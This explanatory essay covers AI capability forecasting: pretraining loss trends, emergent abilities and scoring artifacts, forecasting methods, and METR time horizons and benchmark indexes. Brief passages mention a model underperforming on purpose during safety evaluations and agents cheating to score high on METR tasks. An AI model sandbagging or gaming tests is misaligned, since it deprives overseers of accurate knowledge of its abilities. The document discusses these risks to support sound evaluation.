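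Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in written steps makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. He describes the later stages as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" from pretraining. On that view, what o3 can do was already present in some form in a model with a loss of about 0.90, and reinforcement learning brought it out. This may describe the network correctly, but it uses "elicit" very loosely, since nobody could have got o3's results from GPT-4o with a reasonable effort at prompting. It also doesn't help forecasters, because someone who knew in 2024 that GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 could not have worked out from that number how much reinforcement learning would later add.

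Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how large this missing part is, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that uses a model's release date and its base model's loss to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index on which Anthropic based its own. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models overall were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) was available without any improvement in loss.

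The two inputs together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The fit is close, but it was made to existing models, including very small and very large ones, whose scores would differ a lot under almost any measure. The release date is also a proxy for what developers learned about post-training in the meantime, so it works as a predictor only while they keep learning at the same rate. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. The OpenAI figures suggest the share could sometimes be even higher for those models. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, which means OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

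### Why the companies' losses cannot be compared

Kaplan also published a loss curve for Anthropic's models, but it can't be used to compare a Claude model with a GPT model, because the companies tested their models on different text and some text is easier to predict. Computer code, for instance, is easier to predict than a poem because it is full of repeated names and fixed phrases.

The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 300 nats. If one company's software splits the file into 300 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.0. If the other's splits it into 400, the average is 0.75. The second model looks much better only because the same total loss is divided among more tokens. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same loss, about 0.36 bits per byte.

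Microsoft could compare its model's loss directly with that of an OpenAI model because it had OpenAI's permission to use the same test text and its model divides text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte and agreeing on new test data.

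Even on a shared test, models would be hard to compare because they are trained on different data. A model trained mostly on code will do well on a sample of OpenAI's code without being more capable in general. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off his chart because the text they were trained on would have made the comparison unfair. The same problem can affect a single company's curve if its newer models are trained on more code than its older ones.

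### The faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's losses fell much faster in 2026 than before. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, analyzed the figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and about 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take over six years at the earlier rate and less than eleven months at the later one.

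The exact multiple is uncertain because the fit estimates two lines and the date at which they meet from 13 points. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

Some of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. The company switched to a new set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The new set has about twice as many tokens, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer pieces, each harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was and the trend before 2026 would look flatter, which would inflate the multiple. The switch wouldn't explain the steep fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed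 its tokens again.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different doubt, that if recent models learned from more code, their loss on a sample of code would fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov's results weaken this concern somewhat. He measured losses on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and his main result was much the same with each. However, he found that losses on single datasets did not always agree so well, and OpenAI's curve uses only one, which the company admits is small. Measuring the same 13 models' loss on ordinary web text would largely settle the question.

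The shape of the scaling law, at least, can't be responsible, because each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less as a model approaches the floor, E. If compute grows steadily, the curve should flatten over time. Nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow near the floor, where small reductions in loss will mean larger gains in ability.

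Even if the acceleration is real, it may not be a new trend. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that it mostly reflects a delay. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Pachocki's explanation is compatible with this, since he attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to AI doing some of the work.

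If the catch-up explanation is right, a longer average is a better guide to the future than either line. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91, and by November 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. Loss therefore fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, around a quarter of the rate since February. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70, the loss at which Pachocki expects new abilities, in under five months at the recent rate but in about a year and a half at the average rate. The scaling law doesn't show which rate will hold, because it gives the loss for a known recipe and amount of compute, but not when a company will have them.

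Anthropic's curve gives the catch-up explanation some further support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If AI assistance or some widely known discovery were the main cause, we would expect the two companies' curves to change in more similar ways.

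Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. Someone who had watched only OpenAI's loss would have expected little progress from 2023 to 2025, when the models improved enormously, and then a jump in the indexes in 2026, which did not happen. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5, 2026, in a note that they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. They think models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as thousands of words of reasoning, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from lower loss and how much from this skill. If the researchers are right, a forecaster would need to track how well models use long outputs separately, because a pretraining loss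 curve contains no information about it.

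## Do abilities appear suddenly, or do the measurements make them look sudden?

Both happen. Some of the best-known jumps in language models' test scores disappear when researchers give partial credit, but others remain. For forecasting, it matters more whether someone could have predicted the jump by testing only weaker models. Researchers made progress on such predictions in 2026, though only with models much smaller than the leading ones.

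### The abilities that seemed to emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on such an ability stay near random guessing up to some model size, then rise well above it. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models, because scores near chance show no trend to extend.

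They collected dozens of examples. In each case below, smaller models from the same family did little or no better than chance.

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
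| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that even well-informed people can badly misjudge a score stuck at chance. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on the Word in Context test, and its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or the way they had trained it. They suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. But PaLM later scored above chance without that change in design, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

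The sizes in the table can change with how a model is trained or prompted. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because of better training data. The size needed for addition varies even more with the method. Fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out their working helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar jump in adding large numbers that came from step-by-step prompting, which someone watching only model size would have missed.

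### The objection from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a model has to get every step right, and its errors are independent. Its chance of a correct final answer is then its accuracy per step raised to the twentieth power.

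| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The average number of wrong steps falls steadily from 4 for the first model to 0.2 for the last, but a tester who grades only the final answer will see the first model almost always fail and the last one usually succeed.

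A smooth scaling law can produce these jumps. If the average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the typical probability of a correct token, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. The chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is roughly that probability to the power n. This approximation assumes that a model's errors are independent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that they are not, but the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

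Small tests make the effect worse. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 per step would solve the 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts. On a 200-question test, it would have an 85% chance of scoring zero, so the tester would probably conclude that it lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only completely correct answers, scores on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved steadily. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

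Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Jumps appeared under only 4 of its 39 scoring rules, and two rules accounted for more than 92% of them. One gives a point only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which gives partial credit, the jumps disappeared.

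"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that created jumps on purpose. Small networks learned to reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But counting only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff made a new "ability" seem to appear at a certain size.

The arithmetic experiment is the most convincing of these because it applies two scoring rules to the same outputs. The experiment with photographs shows that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use each rule, since two very common rules would account for most of the jumps even if scoring had no effect. Selection is also a problem. Schaeffer and colleagues' figures of about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model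 families imply up to 88,000 combinations, and a few of those would show a jump by chance. Despite their paper's title, they claim only that some reported jumps are products of measurement, and they do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Why partial credit does not settle the matter

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were still at chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not help them predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

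Users also often need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make the same point about policy, where the quantity that matters may be all-or-nothing. If a model goes from completing 1% of some dangerous task to completing 82% of it, the risk changes even if accuracy per step improved smoothly.

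The effect should be larger for long tasks such as AI research. If a project had 1,000 steps and one mistake ruined it, a model with an accuracy of 0.99 per step would finish 0.004% of its projects. At 0.999 it would finish 37%, and at 0.9999 it would finish 90%. A mistake is less likely to ruin a real project, because a researcher or an AI agent can notice it and go back. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how well a model recovers from its mistakes, which accuracy per step does not measure.

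Progress that looks smooth in hindsight can still be hard to forecast. The first three models in the 20-step table have error rates per step of 20%, 10% and 5%. A forecaster who expected the next model to halve the error rate again would predict 2.5%, which gives a 60% chance of a fully correct answer. The fourth model actually has an error rate of 1% and a score of 82%, so a mistake of 1.5 percentage points in the error rate becomes a mistake of about 22 points in the score. The forecaster also has to choose the right kind of partial credit in advance, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues could choose it after seeing the results.

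Some jumps remain even when the score gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at many points during pretraining on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. Snell and colleagues also found a threshold on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with a score based on probabilities. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps but not those on MMLU and C-Eval, so researchers have to check task by task whether scoring explains a jump.

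### The part played by chance

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities if their random seeds differ. The seed determines a model's initial weights and may also determine the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many small models to add numbers, changing only the seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, with few in between.

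A jump in ability between two model sizes may reflect luck in individual training runs. If 30% of runs at one size learn a skill and 60% do at the next, the average score rises gradually. But a developer who trains one model of each size may get a failure and then a success, which looks like a sudden jump, or two successes, which look like no change. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a smooth curve or a sharp one by choosing different random seeds from their own results.

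In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar randomness in when abilities appear. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned sooner on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds. In each run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low for a long time and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump.

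Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. For the number task, one head had to learn to look at the previous token and another had to find the place to copy from. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the model from just before it. This produced most of the improvement without further training. They think loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small skills, each of which appears suddenly at a different time.

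If that is right, an ability may appear with only a little more training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, warns that testing a partly trained model therefore gives developers limited assurance about the finished one. But the evidence comes from elementary skills in models with under a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated skills behave the same way. A skill that combines hundreds of smaller ones might appear more gradually, for the same reason that the loss falls gradually.

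### How often test scores follow a trend

Sudden jumps are only one way a trend can fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted published results on 46 tasks against pretraining loss. On 18 tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly, as the usual formula implies. On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse with lower loss, changed direction or rose suddenly.

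Scores on the same task could also follow different patterns in two laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different network design and a different number of answer choices. One set of results did not show the trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because the models' losses were too similar.

The 39% comes from one collection of small models and familiar tests, so it is a poor estimate of how predictable abilities are in general. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulty. The result still shows that a forecaster can't assume a trend exists without checking. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the wider literature as mixed and notes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity without removing it. The review also cites a more encouraging finding,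 that models pretrained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss.

Replacing loss with a measure tied to the task may help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of training and used them to predict the model's scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. Measures based on expert solutions to each task predicted the scores better than loss or compute did. However, a model may already have begun to acquire the tested abilities by 80,000 steps.

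### Forecasting from models that still fail

The hardest case is an ability that no existing model has. Snell and colleagues studied it by fine-tuning existing models, or training them a little further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in development, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made this happen even earlier.

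They turned this into a forecast in three steps:

1. Take copies of a small model from various points in its pretraining, and fine-tune each one on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, D, estimate the loss E at which scores begin to rise. Fit the formula E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
3. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

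Snell and colleagues used only OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters to predict the loss at which the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions would begin to improve on four benchmarks. Each prediction was within 0.1 of the correct loss. They then removed the copies of the small model saved later in training to find out how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, the first model to succeed had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the most advanced model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 2 for the other two benchmarks.

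An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a big difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast results on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost nothing. They predicted that scores would begin to rise once the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta had released no larger LLaMA 2 model. In the cases they could check, the larger models already existed, so these were tests on known results rather than forecasts.

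van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, extended the reach a great deal by making the test easier. They gave each model part of a worked solution. One method shows the model the first part of the solution, and another shows all of it with some of the words blanked out. A third method lets a stronger model that has the solution influence each word the tested model writes. Small models that score near zero on the original problems begin to succeed with enough help, which gives the forecaster a trend to extend.

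Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained with 10^18 operations scores 20% when it gets half of each solution, and a model with ten times the compute reaches the same score with 40% of each solution. If every further tenfold increase in compute replaces another tenth of the solution, a model with 10^23 operations should score 20% with no help at all. The researchers' formula expresses this trade. Let C be the logarithm of compute and H the amount of help. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

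score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the three β values are constants fitted to the small models. The full version also allows for a minimum and a maximum score. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. The largest has 25 billion parameters, used 10^23 operations and scored 25.9% on GSM8K. They fitted the formula only to models with at most a thousandth of that compute and predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary trend line through the same small models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one case, the ordinary trend line predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

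This is the best evidence so far that a model's future abilities can be visible in models that still fail the test, but it has several weaknesses as a guide to real forecasts. The 3-point result came from the method with the stronger model. When van Adrichem and colleagues used either of the other two methods alone over long distances on Delphi, it missed by a wide margin. A forecaster who didn't know the answer might have trusted the wrong method. The result also depended on training several models at most of the small sizes to average out luck. With only one model at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. And hints require a known solution, so they can't be used on unsolved research problems.

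### Forecasting during a training run

Another approach is to watch a model's internal parts while it trains. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, did this in the Pythia models for the ability to copy from repeated sequences. Howe also trained 45 tiny models on an artificial language to test the method more strictly. The ability could develop in 30 of them, but Howe made it impossible in the other 15, either by removing all repetition from the data or by giving the network too few layers. Those 15 runs test whether the warning sign also appears when no ability follows, which would make it useless.

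The component that attends to the previous token formed about 975 training steps before the ability appeared, a lead of roughly 15% of the run. An alarm based on loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when the ability appeared, but it typically came only 50 steps ahead. Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 other runs. There were no false alarms in the runs without repetition.

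Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training new models. Its interval was right for 10 out of 10 models with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and for 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. Both results met or exceeded the intended 90%. The rule again produced no false alarms.

The rule failed when Howe tried to break it. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the component formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, so every alarm was false. Waiting for both the component and a slight improvement in copying removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the training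 step of the alarm. The revised rule passed another blind test on five models.

A company could not simply apply this method to its next large model. Howe's models had only two layers, and the method needs a known internal warning sign. Howe notes that no such sign is known for most abilities of concern, and that leading companies have only one run of each large model and no versions with the ability deliberately blocked.

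None of these studies shows that its results carry over to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Delphi's largest model used only a twenty-fifth of the compute of PaLM, a 2022 model, and the largest model on which Snell and colleagues checked their predictions had 13 billion parameters. OpenAI forecast the programming performance of GPT-4, a much larger model, but left out the hardest problems.

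In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers still disagreed on how unpredictable leaps in ability are, and that nobody could yet tell whether new methods would make them easier to forecast. Later that year, studies by Howe and by van Adrichem and colleagues provided good evidence that some leaps can be forecast. To find out whether this works for frontier models, a developer would have to choose tasks that all its current models fail, publish predictions for the next model before training it, and report the misses as well as the successes.

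## What do tests and trend lines measure, and what do they miss?

A test result is a lower limit on what an AI system can do, because a better prompt or more computing time might have improved the result. Measures that combine many tests are more informative, and most of them show faster progress since 2024. However, they rely mainly on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can mark, and the best systems keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure. The apparent size of the speed-up also depends on the scale of the graph.

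### What a single test shows

A test can show that a model has an ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that developers make when they treat failed tests as evidence that a model is safe. One is that the testers got the model's best performance, though a model might underperform on purpose. Another is that a model must be able to do the test task before it can do the dangerous one, which is false if the model can do the dangerous task in a way the testers haven't thought of.

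How hard testers need to try depends on what they want to know. If they are worried about criminals misusing a model, they only have to get more out of it than criminals could, which is easier because they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training. If they want to know what a system could do on its own, they have to get close to the most it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could show that they had succeeded. Tests for self-improvement face the second, harder problem, since an AI system working on its successor might use methods that its testers never tried.

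The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does on a quick test and how well it can do, and it can be very large. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one test and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. More computing time can also raise scores. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its new o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest with one attempt at each, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

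In a 2023 review, Tom Davidson and colleagues compared many such techniques, including prompting methods and tool use, by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

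The gap is smaller when testers are careful. METR (2026) ran the same tasks on an old and a new version of the software that connects models to their tools. With the new software, the length of task that GPT-4o could handle fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in scores was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, and it almost disappeared on a revised set of tasks. Task lengths grew from minutes to hours between these models, so the choice of software can't explain the overall trend, but it could make an ordinary improvement between two successive models look like a jump.

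The gap can also stay hidden for years. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but the first systematic studies of step-by-step prompting came out in 2022. Testers who made a reasonable effort before then would not have known to try it. Capability can therefore jump without a new training run when someone finds a better way to use an existing model.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Single tests are also hard to compare, because 60% on one may be more impressive than 80% on another. METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by asking how long each would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

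1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. It averages the successful times with the geometric mean, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. Staff connect the model to tools and adjust the setup on a small, separate set of tasks. This is the elicitation step.
3. The resulting AI agent attempts every task in the main set six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it got a high score by cheating.
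4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As before, σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

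Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20% of the tasks that take them 8 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Eight hours is four doublings of 30 minutes, so the curve halves the odds with each doubling. The odds are even at 2 hours, which is the agent's time horizon, and the curve predicts a success rate of 67% on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks.

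The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model with a 2-hour horizon may reliably complete some 2-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

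The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster. A 50% failure rate is too high for most practical purposes, so METR also publishes an 80% time horizon. In the example above it would be 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% figure.

The 80% time horizon adds less information than it appears to. According to a METR note on the limitations of time horizons (2026), the fitted curve has only two parameters, so getting better at very hard tasks can flatten it and lower an agent's 80% horizon, even if the agent has not got worse at anything. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

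### Combining many benchmarks

An ordinary benchmark is useful for only a few years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, an exam benchmark on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Once the leading models are all near that ceiling, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer show which model is better.

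The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for comparing people who took different tests. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 27%, 50% and 73% for models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150. If the slope were 0.2, the predicted scores would be 12%, 50% and 88%.

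Epoch starts with only the scores and looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. Two models that were never given the same test can still be compared if other models were given both tests, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic's version, AECI, uses the same method but adds results from the company's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Anthropic published the scores as a graph in the reports that accompany new models, so the article's figures had to be estimated by measuring the positions of the dots. The internal benchmarks may make AECI more accurate for very strong models, for which public tests are often too easy. But outsiders can't recalculate AECI or see which tests caused a change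 in the score.

### What the trends show

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by only 6 points a year. The highest score in the summer of 2026 was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024.

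Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the WeirdML benchmark. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those in the next six months, and repeated this as it added newer AI models. This is a good test for forecasting because each curve is scored only on results that were not used to fit it.

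Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not determine from data up to April 2026 whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, which is the most important question for takeoff.

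WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't been training them for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The timing of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October. If the change began in April, reasoning models can't have started it, but the measures may be too noisy to date it to within a few months.

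METR's estimates of the doubling time fell when it revised its tasks in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) | 3.6 times |
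| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models with the revised tasks, so the second and third columns don't cover exactly the same models. It attributes the steeper line to its new estimates, which were lower for older models and higher for several recent ones. GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better, but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

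Forecasts are very sensitive to these differences. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours on the revised tasks. A horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, is five doublings away. AI would reach it in July 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. The original paper's extrapolation had given 2030.

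All these dates assume that the doubling time stays the same. If it keeps getting shorter, the forecast also depends on how quickly it shortens, and there is little data on that. METR's note on limitations cites a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which changing this one assumption moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### When models outgrow the tests

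A time horizon is reliable only if the agent fails at a good number of the longer tasks. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the 8-hour tasks and the test has no longer ones. Its horizon is above 8 hours, but the exact figure depends on how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, the horizon is 32 hours. If they fall to a quarter, it is 16 hours, and if they fall only to two thirds, it is about 86 hours.

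In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which helped create an impression that progress was speeding up. But as Lee points out, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

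The measurement therefore could not show whether Opus 4.6 was a jump. Opus 4.5 had come out 73 days earlier, and the three doubling times in the table imply that a model on trend would have reached 6.9, 7.8 or 9.4 hours by then, all inside the interval. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks, but METR warns in its note against reading much into small differences. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

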